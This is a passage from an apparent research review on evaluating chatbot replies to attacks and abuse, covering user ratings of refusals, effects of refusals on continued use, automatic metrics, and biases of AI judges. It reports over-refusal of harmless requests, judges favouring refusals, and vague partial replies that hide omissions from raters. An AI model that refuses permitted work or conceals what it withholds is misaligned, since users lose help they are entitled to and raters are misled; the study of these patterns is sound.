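| Direct refusal | 2.1 | 3.6 | 2.7 |

People rated full compliance highest and direct refusal lowest on every scale. Partial compliance lost less than half as many points as direct refusal. This agrees with an earlier experiment that Li and colleagues cite, in which people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than informative ones.

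Participants rated partial compliance at least as transparent as refusals that gave a reason, even though the partially compliant replies were deliberately vague and hid that they were withholding something. Under the reply labels, many of these replies were closer to evasion than to an answer that supplies part of what the user wanted. Because raters can't penalise an omission they don't notice, optimising for these ratings could reward evasive replies.

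In Zheng and colleagues' study, direct refusals scored about 4.1 for appropriateness when the participant's motive was harmful and 3.1 when it was harmless. Satisfaction with direct refusals was also about 0.7 points higher when the motive was harmful. For partial compliance, the motive made little difference. Zheng and colleagues conclude that participants with harmful motives reacted worse to refusals than those with harmless ones, but their regression doesn't support this. It includes a variable for whether the reply suited the motive, which the motive and the reply style already determine, so the separate coefficients have no unique values. Adding them together still gives the difference between the averages.

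The participants therefore gave the system some credit for refusing the right requests. But they still rated full compliance about 5.8 for appropriateness when the motive was harmful, well above any direct refusal. The researchers had screened every reply to make sure it contained nothing harmful, so a participant pretending to be a thief still read an ordinary answer about phones. The study shows how people react to refusals of ambiguous requests, but it can't show whether they would approve of a reply that gave a poison dose. It also depended on role play, and the researchers couldn't check whether participants stayed in character.

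### Whether users continue after a refusal

In November 2026, Kireyev measured whether users sent another message after the first reply, rather than asking for their opinions. People who send risky prompts are more likely to leave whatever the reply is, so simply comparing users who got refusals with users who got answers would be misleading. For the chatbot Koala-13b, the share of users who sent another message was 21 percentage points lower after a refusal in the simple comparison, but 3 points lower after adjustment.

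The adjustment relies on the fact that chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. The method has five steps:

1. Label the first reply in each conversation as a refusal or not.
2. Convert the user's first message into 1,024 numbers that represent its content, and add a moderation score for its risk.
3. Train a program to predict from these numbers how likely the model is to refuse the message. Call this probability *e*.
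4. Train another program to predict how likely the user is to continue if the model answers. Call this *m*.
5. Compare what users did after refusals with *m*, then use the conversations with answers to correct errors in *m*.

If *Y* is 1 when the user continues and 0 otherwise, and *R* is the number of refusals, the estimated effect is

effect = (1/*R*) × [ Σ over refusals of (*Y* − *m*) − Σ over answers of (*e*/(1 − *e*)) × (*Y* − *m*) ].

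The first sum measures how far users fell short of the prediction after refusals. The second gives the most weight to prompts that the model answered but was likely to refuse, since these are the best evidence of what would have happened without a refusal.

In one example, ten conversations opened with the same request for a cartoon episode. GPT-4 Turbo refused nine times and answered once. One user left after a refusal. The predicted chance of continuing after an answer, *m*, was 0.293, so this conversation adds −0.293 to the total. The user who got an answer also left, although *m* was 0.371. With *e* at 0.497, the weight *e*/(1 − *e*) is 0.988, so that conversation adds 0.988 × 0.371 = +0.367. This corrects for a prediction that was too high for prompts like this one. Across all 36,410 conversations with that model, the result is a drop of 13.4 percentage points in the chance of continuing.

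Kireyev applied the method to 15 models. Four of them appeared in two sets of conversations, which made 19 combinations of model and data. Thirteen of these had enough data for a precise estimate. Below, "risky" describes conversations the researcher collected for their higher moderation scores, and "general" describes an ordinary sample of traffic.

| Model | Conversations from | Change in users continuing (points) | 95% interval |
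|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023, risky | April–June 2023 | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023, risky | November 2023–March 2024 | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | April–August 2023 | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024, risky | January–May 2024 | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o, general | August–October 2024 | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | April–August 2023 | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
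| GPT-4o, risky | August–November 2024 | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, risky | August 2024–April 2025 | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | April–August 2023 | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, general | August 2024–April 2025 | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, risky | April–July 2025 | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b, untuned | April–August 2023 | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, risky | June 2023–February 2024 | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

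Seven of the 13 estimates show significant drops of 2.9 to 17.4 points. The other six show no clear effect, but they vary in precision. The interval for GPT-4.1 mini rules out a drop of even one point, while the interval for GPT-3.5 Turbo is so wide that the effect could be large in either direction. The three GPT-4 versions seem to improve over time, but their intervals overlap heavily. GPT-4o had a larger drop in general traffic than in the risky set, so the effect depends on the users as well as the model.

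The main assumption is that, once two prompts match in content and risk score, nothing else affects both the chance of a refusal and the chance that the user continues. A sign of a jailbreak that the 1,024 numbers miss would violate this assumption, since the model might react to it and users who write such prompts might be unusually persistent. For six of the 13 estimates, Kireyev calculated that a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of refusal to overturn the matched-pair result. A weaker factor could overturn the others. Six of the seven drops remained significant when a second classifier labeled the refusals, though those intervals don't account for repeat users.

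The outcome also covers only one conversation, so someone who pastes a prompt into a new chat counts as having left the first one, even though they are still using the service. In one pair, the same person sent the same prompt twice in a month, and left after the refusal but continued after the answer. Pairs from the same user were common, but when Kireyev compared only different users, the drops for the GPT-4 models were at least as large.

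A user who continues the conversation isn't necessarily satisfied. Of the non-empty messages that users sent after a refusal, 58% repeated or rephrased the request and another 20% tried jailbreak tactics. After an answer, only 6.5% tried such tactics. The method records the same loss when an attacker gives up after a good refusal as when a nurse gives up after an over-refusal. A company may care about both losses, but only the second is evidence of a bad reply.

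All of these models are old by December 2026, and the most recent conversations date from July 2025. Newer models also word their refusals differently, which could affect how people rate them. For the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo, the drop was 16.6 points for short refusals and 9.6 for long ones. The method would work on newer logs, but the percentages would have to be measured again for current models.

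### Ratings of replies to abuse

An abusive message often contains no request, so raters can't judge the reply by whether it fulfils one. *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (2019) gives the most detailed ratings of replies to such messages. The researchers sent sexualised messages to 17 chatbots and collected 2,441 replies. Crowdworkers who had not written the messages then scored the replies for appropriateness, which their instructions defined as "acceptable behaviour in a work environment".

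Polite refusal scored highest, averaging 0.480 on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving no reply came second with 0.445. Jokes and "I don't know" both scored 0.429, and telling the user off scored 0.423. Flirting (0.344) and insulting the user back (0.341) scored lowest.

Part of this ranking follows from how the researchers chose the raters. They removed anyone who usually gave high scores to sexual replies from adult chatbots, judging them careless or unsuitable. This probably removed some careless raters, but it also removed people who sincerely liked flirtatious replies, which partly guaranteed a low score for flirting. The filtering doesn't explain why polite refusal ranked above jokes or silence.

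The best reply also depended on the type of abuse. After sexual demands, an answer that avoided the question scored 0.483, slightly above polite refusal. After questions about the chatbot's gender or sexuality, the same approach scored 0.376 and ranked tenth out of 12.

Other studies measured different outcomes and found that different replies worked best. In work that Xu and colleagues summarise, people told to abuse a chatbot enjoyed apologetic, sympathetic replies more than avoidance or counterattacks. Another team measured whether users repeated the abuse, and found that changing the subject while using the person's name worked better than showing sympathy or confronting them. A reply that people enjoy may therefore do little to stop the abuse, so an evaluator has to decide whether enjoyment or stopping the abuse matters more.

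*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) also measured behaviour, using chatbots that talked to people who had posted toxic comments online. In the first wave, 29% of conversations contained hostility and 12% showed signs of self-reflection. After the researchers redesigned the chatbots' approach, hostility fell to 11% and signs of self-reflection rose to 34%. These percentages cover only people who answered the opening question. In many of the hostile conversations, participants gave up, which would count against the chatbot if the evaluator measured only whether users stayed.

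Current systems also produce replies that the 2019 categories don't describe. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 48 conversations with each of eight model configurations. In each conversation, the model had a harmless task and the user became increasingly abusive over five turns. By the last turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro had ended half of its conversations with no offer to resume. Claude Fable 5 never did that and always said it was still available, but it did some work on a task in only 7 of its 48 final replies, compared with 38 for GPT-5.5.

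Guey and colleagues collected no human quality ratings, so their results don't show which behaviour people prefer. Their labels suggest asking raters separately whether the system set a limit, whether it remained available, and whether it continued the work. A customer who swears at the garden shop's assistant while asking about tomatoes may accept the limit and still be annoyed if the assistant doesn't answer the question.

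### Safety and engagingness in Bot Adversarial Dialogue

In 2020, Xu and colleagues scored chatbots separately on safety and engagingness for Bot Adversarial Dialogue. One of their safety methods replaced a risky reply with a fixed, noncommittal sentence. Another changed the subject to a randomly chosen safe topic, such as paddleboarding.

They then trained a chatbot on examples with these safe replies in place of the originals. It was safer than the existing chatbots they tested and about as engaging. But if such replies are rare, an engagingness score for a whole conversation is little evidence of how engaging the paddleboarding reply itself is. These chatbots were also far less capable than current ones, which could decline a request without changing the subject.

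The attackers gave the first safety ratings. After each reply, they marked it as safe or unsafe and, if it was unsafe, guessed what share of the population would agree: almost nobody, under 10%, under half or more than half. Three other people then checked the labels. Asking attackers to predict other people's opinions is a sensible way to reduce the influence of their own, but they still had a reason to see their attacks as successful.

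Zheng and colleagues similarly had people rate single replies separately for satisfaction and ethical appropriateness. Direct refusals lost more points for satisfaction than for ethical appropriateness, so people distinguished between the two questions, although the two ratings still moved in the same direction.

### When dislike is evidence of a bad reply

When a system refuses a harmless request, a low rating is good evidence that the reply was poor. Most of the ethical refusals in Chatbot Arena followed prompts that the moderation tool hadn't flagged, and Pasch describes many of these prompts as harmless jokes or questions about cheating in video games. If a system refuses to tell a joke and the user votes for another system that tells one, the vote measures quality reasonably well.

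For real attacks, the inference also requires that a good reply satisfy the person who asked. But satisfaction can be misleading even when nobody is attacking. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 experiment in which 599 people saw true answers, false answers and refusals in response to factual questions. When the system never refused, average satisfaction on a 1-to-5 scale was roughly 3.8 for true answers and 3.0 for false ones. Refusals without an explanation scored about 1.2. Participants also rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, so they could often tell that something was wrong and still preferred false answers to refusals.

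The refusals in that experiment either gave no reason or cited a lack of ability, and the participants had nothing to lose from a false answer. Someone who needed to know a safe drug dose might prefer a refusal. Still, the less satisfying reply was clearly the better one, since a false answer about health or law can do real damage.

An attacker also wants the system to fail, so the garden shop's customer and a bystander who knew about the dog would probably rank the replies in opposite orders. None of these studies had attackers and bystanders score the same replies for quality, so the size of this difference is unknown.

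User ratings are still useful for comparing refusals. In both the Arena votes and the controlled study, people preferred refusals that engaged with the request to bare ones. If two systems both decline to give a poison dose, users' preference may well identify the better-written reply. The main exception is vague replies, which users may rate highly because they can't see what is missing. Evaluators shouldn't use these ratings to decide whether a system should have declined.

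### Differences between groups of raters

Bystanders don't share the attacker's interest in the result, but they still disagree with each other. In the 2019 abuse study, raters aged 45 and over gave jokes an average score of 0.308 and ranked them last, while those aged 25 to 34 gave them 0.445 and ranked them second. Differences between men and women were small and not statistically significant. However, only 190 raters provided usable demographic data, and 60 of them were women, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

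Personality, like age, is related to how people rate replies. Nahar and colleagues measured participants' need for closure, meaning how strongly they prefer definite answers to uncertainty. People with a high need for closure gave lower ratings overall to systems that refused to answer, and distinguished less between true and false answers. Most evaluators won't want to give every rater a personality test, but they can check whether a few raters consistently give refusals very low scores.

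An average can hide such differences, so the evaluator should keep individual scores and report a separate average for each large group, especially if one group makes up most of the system's users.

Small groups need caution, though. For two groups with standard deviation *s* and a true difference *d*, a common rule puts the number of ratings needed in each group at

*n* ≈ 16*s*²/*d*²,

which gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The abuse ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.18. Detecting the difference of 0.137 between the two age groups' scores for jokes would take about 28 ratings per group. Detecting the difference of 0.051 between polite refusal and "I don't know" would take about 200. Several ratings from one person count for less than the same number from different people, so the real requirement is higher.

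### Choices before collecting ratings

At least three bystanders should score each reply to an attack. Like labellers, they need to read the whole conversation. If the evaluator also collects the attacker's own rating, it belongs in a separate column.

Raters also need to know the system's rules. A rater who doesn't know whether the garden shop allows its assistant to discuss toxic doses has to guess, and raters will guess differently. The workplace standard from the abuse study works well as a short instruction for rating a customer service bot, but poorly for a bot that writes crime fiction. Evaluators should report which standard they chose, since a score for workplace behaviour doesn't measure quality in general.

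Each question put to raters should cover one property of the reply. Zheng and colleagues asked participants to judge appropriateness by how well the reply balanced helpfulness with avoiding harm. That works for an overall judgement, but a score of 3 could mean that the reply was unhelpful, dangerous or a little of both. The next table shows separate questions, with plausible answers for the three replies to the customer who wants to poison a dog.

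| Question | Gives the dose | One-line refusal | Declines and suggests fences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reply contain anything that the rules say to withhold? | Yes | No | No |
| How closely does it address the subject of the message? (1–5) | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| How much does it help with any legitimate need? (1–5) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| If it declines, how clear and civil is it? (1–5) | Not applicable | 4 | 5 |

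The safety question can come last on the form, so that raters are less likely to lower a reply's other scores because they just marked it as dangerous. Using different raters for safety and quality would separate the two judgments more reliably, but it costs more. If the evaluator uses side-by-side votes instead, "both good" and "both bad" should be separate options, because a single tie button combines two opposite opinions.

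In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, refusals with an explanation scored 1.91 when participants saw two among 18 replies, but 1.41 when they saw four. An evaluator who puts all the attacks into one batch may therefore get lower scores for the same refusals. Mixing attacks with ordinary conversations helps, and the mixture should be the same for every system compared. Otherwise, a system could lose points because its raters had already read too many refusals from another system.

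## How automatic metrics and AI judges rate the same replies

Few evaluators can pay three outside raters to read every reply, so programs do most of the scoring. A program applies the same procedure to every turn, even where it doesn't suit the turn. How an attack distorts the score depends on what the program computes.

### Similarity and fluency

The baseline metric in DSTC11, the 2023 competition, averages two scores. For the first, Rodríguez-Cantelar and colleagues convert the reply and the last sentence before it into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measure how similar the lists are. The second is the probability that a small language model assigns to the reply given the conversation, which is used as a proxy for fluency.

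Here are invented scores for replies to the garden shop customer who wants to poison a dog. The echo reply repeats the customer's request with a word or two changed.

| Reply | Similarity | Fluency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Gives the dose | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Echoes the attack | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The stock refusal comes last because it has almost nothing in common with a sentence about dogs and poison. If the assistant said it can't help with poisoning a dog, its similarity score would rise, but the refusal would be no safer. Two systems that refuse the same attacks can get different scores because of their wording.

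For ordinary questions, the similarity between question and reply is a rough but reasonable guide to quality, since a good answer to a question about weedkiller will usually mention weedkiller. It fails on attacks because it doesn't measure whether the system should have answered. Repetition attacks are probably the worst case. If a user sends one word forty times and the system sends it back, the similarity is nearly perfect, and language models also tend to assign continued repetition a fairly high probability.

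The metric also compares the reply with only one sentence. If the customer asks for the dose and then adds a cheerful "thanks", the best-matching reply may be "you're welcome".

### Trained metrics

Trained reference-free metrics learn from examples of good and bad replies. Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025) point out in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems* that the bad examples are often replies from unrelated conversations. Topic alone is usually enough to identify these, so a metric learns little about replies that are on topic but bad. Such a metric treats an echo of the attack as relevant, while a bare refusal could have come from any conversation.

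*Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* describes training a chatbot to maximise each metric's score. The chatbot learned to copy the conversation, to give the same reply every time, or to fill a fixed template with words from the conversation. Copying the conversation outscored human-written replies in 12 of 18 combinations of metric and dataset. On one set of everyday conversations, the USR metric gave copied text 9.43 and human replies 7.90.

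The effect on refusals is harder to predict. Several metrics gave high scores to fixed, polite sentences, and stock refusals fit that description. One of the high-scoring sentences expressed sympathy and asked what had happened. A system that gave this reply to every attacker would be harmless but useless, and it could still score well. Some trained metrics may therefore overrate stock refusals that the DSTC11 baseline underrates, in which case no single correction would work for all automatic metrics.

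### AI judges and refusals

An AI judge can recognise an attack, but its developers have usually trained it to refuse some requests itself, which may affect how it scores other systems' refusals. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) tested this on the 49,938 Chatbot Arena comparisons from the earlier study of users' votes. The two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, were given each prompt and both replies, without the names of the models that wrote them, and chose the better reply or declared a tie. The table counts a tie as half a win.

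| Reply | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 51.5% | 50.5% | 51.5% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 52.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Technical disclaimer | 45.5% | 47.5% | 45.5% |
| Technical refusal | 35.5% | 34.0% | 28.5% |
| Ethical refusal | 28.5% | 40.5% | 34.5% |

Both judges scored ethical refusals higher than users did, but this was not true of technical refusals. When a tie counts as half a win, GPT-4o's score for ethical refusals is 12 points above the users' score, and Llama's is 6 points above. The raw win rates are 31% for GPT-4o, 27% for Llama and 8% for users, but they exaggerate the gap because users declared more than twice as many ties as the judges did.

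Pasch then adjusted for the length of the replies, their similarity to the prompt and what the opponent did. The next table shows how many percentage points each kind of refusal took off the chance of winning.

| Reply | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusal | 32 | 12 | 23 |
| Technical refusal | 20 | 20 | 29 |

Users penalised ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both AI judges penalised technical refusals more. Llama also penalised technical refusals more than users did, so the judges don't favour refusals in general.

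The judges also gave more credit for similarity to the prompt than users did. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity raised a reply's chance of winning by 3.3 points with GPT-4o and 3.8 with Llama, but 0.4 with users. This effect is small compared with the penalty for refusing, but it favours the same replies as the DSTC11 baseline.

### Bias or a different standard

Pasch calls the judges' tendency to rate ethical refusals favourably a "moderation bias". On this view, developers trained the judges to refuse certain requests, so the judges give high ratings to the same behaviour in other systems, even when it is overcautious. If developers use these judges to train or select new models, those models may refuse more and more often, regardless of what users want.

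The judges might instead be applying a sensible safety standard that users ignore because they want the answer. The garden shop's customer would vote against any refusal, and a judge would be right to disagree. Pasch deliberately doesn't say which explanation is correct, and the data can't show which it is because the analysis doesn't separate requests that deserved a refusal from those that didn't. Since many of the refused prompts on Chatbot Arena were harmless, bias probably explains at least some of the gap. The study also left out longer conversations, partly because they could contain jailbreak attempts, so it provides little evidence about how judges treat sustained attacks.

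A fairer test would compare harmful requests with merely sensitive ones, because a judge applying a sensible standard should rate refusals higher than people do mainly when the request is harmful. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, come close to this test with three newer judges (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash). They used a program to find recurring differences between replies in 27,734 pairs that people had already compared, and had a language model describe each difference. They then estimated how much each difference changed a reply's chance of winning.

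For potentially sensitive requests, Claude gave about 4 points less credit than people did for answering instead of refusing, while the other two judges were closer to people. For inappropriate or harmful requests, both Claude and GPT-5.1 gave about 6 points less. GPT-5.1's results therefore fit the idea of a safety standard fairly well, but Claude was also stricter about requests that were only sensitive. This evidence is weak because the categories are a language model's descriptions of statistical patterns, and nobody sorted the requests by hand. The judges are also about a year old.

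An AI judge may favour its own company's models partly because they refuse the same things it does, which is another reason to choose a judge from a different company. GPT-5.1 preferred replies from OpenAI's models 12 points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the cases where only GPT-5.1 preferred the OpenAI reply, one reply fulfilled a harmful request and the other refused it.

### Warnings before harmful content

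AI judges can also be too lenient. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), national AI safety institutes and other government bodies sent prompts in ten languages to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. An AI judge and human annotators decided whether each reply was acceptable. The judge and the annotators disagreed on more than 5% of replies in six of the languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. In every non-English language where the institutes tested jailbreaks, those prompts caused the most disagreement.

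The most common reason the judge and the annotator disagreed was that the judge accepted replies that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. In one example, a user has a lock of a named person's hair and asks whether it will work for a DNA test. The reply explains what the test requires and recommends getting legal advice. The judge accepted the reply as factual and noted the warning, while the annotator rejected it because the details would help the user carry out the test.

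Judges may overrate cautious wording, which would explain both their leniency here and their favorable scores for ethical refusals. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites an experiment in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. However, Pasch's judges scored ethical disclaimers slightly lower than users did, which doesn't fit this explanation. Many of those disclaimers probably came before harmless answers, so they may not be comparable.

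The disagreement rates are only a rough guide to current judges. Most languages had few annotators, and the results come from a single run. The institutes also pasted the system's instructions and the jailbreak into one message, which may have made the attacks harder to recognise. Still, an evaluator should separately check replies that begin with a warning, because a judge that accepts them would pass the garden shop's assistant even if it called poisoning a crime and then stated the dose.

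### Tests with deliberately bad replies

Researchers usually test a metric's robustness by damaging a good reply and checking whether its score falls. In 2025, Vasselli and colleagues built a benchmark of four kinds of bad reply:

- replies with a speaker tag such as "teacher:" at the front
- fixed replies such as "Hello"
- ungrammatical replies, for example with the words in reverse order
- replies that repeat the previous message or, in some conversations, a supplied fact

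The paper used 100 everyday conversations from DailyDialog and 60 fact-based ones from Topical-Chat. Its method section defines success as the good reply scoring higher, so 1 would be a perfect result. Its results table instead gives the share of cases in which the bad reply succeeded, so lower is better. These are the results for DailyDialog.

| Metric | Speaker tags | Fixed replies | Ungrammatical | Repeated context |
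|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 7% | 6% | 3% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5, weighted | 1% | 4% | 3% | 39% |
| GPT-4o, direct | 27% | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, weighted | 3% | 3% | 1% | 5% |

UniEval, a small trained metric, usually scored a reply that repeated the conversation higher than a good one. On Topical-Chat it did so only 4% of the time, so testing on that dataset alone would have missed the problem. The replies there are about three times as long, which may make copying easier to detect, and UniEval's training data came from the same collection.

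The direct version of GPT-4o gives a whole number from 1 to 5. The weighted version uses the probability *P*(*v*) that the model assigns to each score *v*:

score = Σ *v* × *P*(*v*).

If the model puts 60% on a score of 4 and 40% on 5, the direct score is 4 and the weighted score is 4.4. Direct scores often tied, so the good reply did not outscore one with a speaker tag. Weighting fixed most of these cases, although the direct scores agreed slightly better with human ratings. A metric's correlation with human ratings is therefore a poor guide to whether bad replies can get high scores.

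*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2023) shows how weak the first AI judges were. It tested seven models and counted a success only when a model scored the original above the damaged version by a set margin, so a higher success rate is better here. The best judge, Google's PaLM 2 Bison, caught random replies 62.3% of the time. No judge caught more than 13.9% of repetitions, and none was robust to every kind of damage. GPT-4o's results are much better, but the margin made the 2023 test stricter, so the two sets of figures don't show how large the improvement is.

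A metric that fails on repeated context will probably overrate a system that echoes insults or nonsense. Passing that test is much weaker evidence that a metric can score replies to attacks, because both studies kept ordinary user messages. Text inside a dialogue can also sway an AI judge for reasons unrelated to quality, and *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that even strong judges were highly susceptible to several such influences.

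Some of the benchmark's bad replies would be good responses to an attack. One is an unfinished apology that asks the user to repeat something. It answers a question about drinks poorly, but it would be close to ideal if a customer had typed the same word forty times.

The same method can work for prompt attacks if the evaluator uses different replies. For each attack, the evaluator writes a good refusal, a warning followed by the forbidden content, and a reply that only repeats the request, then checks whether the metric ranks the refusal first.

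### Reliability on ordinary conversations

The two competitions show how well metrics work when few users, if any, are attacking. In DSTC11, the baseline's correlation with human scores was 0.18 for single replies, compared with 0.49 for the winner. For whole conversations, excluding the three Spanish ones, the correlation was 0.35 for the baseline and 0.62 for the winner.

The winning team combined several trained models with scores from GPT-3.5, and used the development data to learn how much weight to give each. Weights that suit everyday chat may not suit refusals. The team's metric was also sensitive to wording. In a second task, Rodríguez-Cantelar and colleagues tested metrics on paraphrased English conversations, and its correlation for whole conversations was 0.30, below the baseline's 0.48.

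The results of DSTC12, the 2025 competition, were worse. Mendonça and colleagues ignored minus signs when averaging because some teams might have scored a dimension backwards. Keeping the signs lowers the averages of the two teams and the baseline, and changes the teams' order.

| Entry | Average without signs | Average with signs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Team 1 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
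| Team 2 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

The baseline's correlation was −0.11 for trust and −0.10 for skill. Reversed scales are unlikely to explain the negative values, since the baseline's prompt asked for scores in the natural direction. With 120 conversations, a correlation has to reach about 0.18 to be distinguishable from zero, so the baseline showed no detectable ability to judge either quality. It did better on repetition (0.39) and overall quality (0.38).

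Part of the problem may be that the human raters and the baseline used different criteria. For proactivity, people rated whether the chatbot moved the conversation along to different topics. The baseline was prompted to rate whether the chatbot anticipated the user's needs, which is hard to judge when the prompt also says to focus only on the chatbot's replies.

All the automatic metrics favoured Mistral, one of six chatbots in the test, while people ranked it significantly lower. The organisers think this is probably why correlations fell so much between the development data and the final test. A bias towards one system can change which system wins, because it doesn't partly cancel out over many conversations as random errors would.

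Newer judges are probably better than the entries in these competitions, but those in Wedgwood and colleagues' study agreed with people on only about 70% of pairs. On Reddit questions about law and academic life, GPT-5.1 agreed with users' preferences about 30% of the time, which is worse than chance. A judge that often agrees with people on one kind of conversation may therefore not do so on another.

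### Checking a judge on attacks

The evaluator should compare the judge with people on attack cases alone, because a correlation over the whole dataset mostly reflects ordinary turns. Even on attack cases, overall agreement can be misleading. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to requests that would shift power, checked its judge on 60 replies. The annotators' majority label was "harmful" for 6 replies, while the judge called all 60 harmless, so they agreed on 90%. Because the judge gave every reply the same label, the agreement expected by chance is also 90%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.

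The judge caught none of the six harmful replies, but six are too few to measure its detection rate, which could still be as high as 39%. About 100 harmful replies would keep the margin of error within 10 percentage points. The human labels need checking too, since agreement between annotators was only 0.42 (kappa).

A second judge can reveal that the first tends to err in one direction. In *PowerBench*, two judges disagreed on whether the system had refused in 151 of 2,880 replies. In 133 of these, only the main judge called the reply a refusal, so it measured a refusal rate 4 percentage points higher than the second judge did. If the main judge wrongly labels replies as refusals more often for some systems than others, the systems' ranking could change.

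*A Coin Flip for Safety* found some types of request on which judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong, so agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are right. It tested specialised safety classifiers on replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the easy refusals. This helps explain why the classifiers did so much worse than WildGuard did in Howard and colleagues' test. An evaluator should check a judge on the same mixture of replies that the judge will score.

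**A rubric for each kind of attack.** The judge needs to know what the system should have done. For the customer who wants to poison a dog, the rubric could be:

- The reply must not name a suitable poison or give a dose, even after a warning.
- A brief refusal is acceptable.
- Advice on keeping the dog out of the garden earns extra credit for helpfulness.
- "Relevance" means how closely the reply addresses the subject of the message, whether or not it is safe.

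*PowerBench* tells its judge to "judge completion, not tone", which is also the rule for labelling disclaimers. Worked examples can also help, but they shouldn't be reused to test the judge. Li and colleagues kept all 25 of their examples out of the 100 replies they used to check GPT-5.5.

A simpler scale may also help. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that two judges from different model families agreed much more on borderline replies when they had two labels to choose from instead of three. With only two labels, however, partial answers no longer have a separate category. Vij and colleagues recommend trying different judges, wordings and prompt languages, and having people review borderline cases.

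**Correcting a judge's scores.** If a judge is consistently too kind to refusals, a small set of human labels can help correct it. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, assume that each human rating reflects an underlying opinion *h*, and that the judge's equivalent is

*j* = *βh* + *γx*.

Here *x* is a feature that affects the judge differently, such as the reply's length. In this case, *x* could be 1 for an ethical refusal and 0 for any other reply. The evaluator estimates *β* and *γ* from the labelled replies, then calculates *h* = (*j* − *γx*) / *β* for the unlabelled ones. If *β* is 1 and *γ* is 0.6, a refusal with a *j* of 1.4 gets an *h* of 0.8. Finally, the evaluator converts *h* into a probability for each possible rating.

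The method improved six judges' agreement with people on data that included Chatbot Arena. For attacks, the labels should come from bystanders who know the system's rules, because correcting the judge to match attackers' votes would lower the scores of good refusals.

An AI judge may refuse to score a reply, return text instead of a number, or stop halfway. In Pasch's study, the analysis of GPT-4o's decisions covers 38 fewer comparisons than the analysis of users' votes, with no explanation. Even if all 38 involved ethical refusals, they would be 1.4% of the ethical refusals in the study, so they can't have changed the result much.

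An AI judge could fail to score many more replies in a dataset full of attacks, and it is most likely to fail on the worst ones. Suppose a judge scores 80 of 100 replies, with an average of 4 out of 5, and refuses to score the other 20. The true average could be anywhere from 3.4, if those 20 all deserved a 1, to 4.2, if they all deserved a 5. An evaluator should report the number of failures for each system and have people score the replies the judge didn't.

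A judge can fail and still return a valid score. One DSTC11 team found that its language model gave constant scores for grammar, so the team submitted random numbers instead. Checking the spread of scores on each dimension would reveal a judge that gives every refusal a 3.

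## Combining and reporting scores when some inputs are attacks

An evaluator with labelled attacks and reliable scores still has to decide which conversations to include in the average. Suppose the garden shop is choosing between two assistants, A and B. Bystanders who know the shop's rules score 800 conversations with each assistant on a scale of 1 to 5.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, ordinary conversations | 4.4 | 4.2 |
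| Average score, conversations with an attack | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Conversations with an attack | 40 (5%) | 160 (20%) |

A's overall average is 0.95 × 4.4 + 0.05 × 2.0 = 4.28, and B's is 0.80 × 4.2 + 0.20 × 3.4 = 4.04. A's average is higher, but attacks made up only 5% of its inputs, compared with 20% of B's. If both had faced 20%, A would have averaged 3.92, below B's 4.04.

The ranking changes at the attack share *p* where the two averages are equal:

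4.4 − 2.4*p* = 4.2 − 0.8*p*, so *p* = 0.2 / 1.6 = 12.5%.

### Removing, pooling or separating the attacks

**Removing the attacks** leaves A ahead by 4.4 to 4.2. This shows which assistant serves ordinary customers better, but it hides how badly A handles attacks. It can also hide over-refusals. If the filter labels a question about which plants are poisonous to dogs as an attack, it removes the kind of question a cautious system is most likely to wrongly refuse.

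**Averaging attacks and ordinary messages together** measures how well each system did with the users it had. The average is misleading when the share of attacks differs between systems or changes over time. If system A's share rose from 5% to 10%, its average would fall from 4.28 to 4.16, even if it handled both attacks and ordinary messages as well as before.

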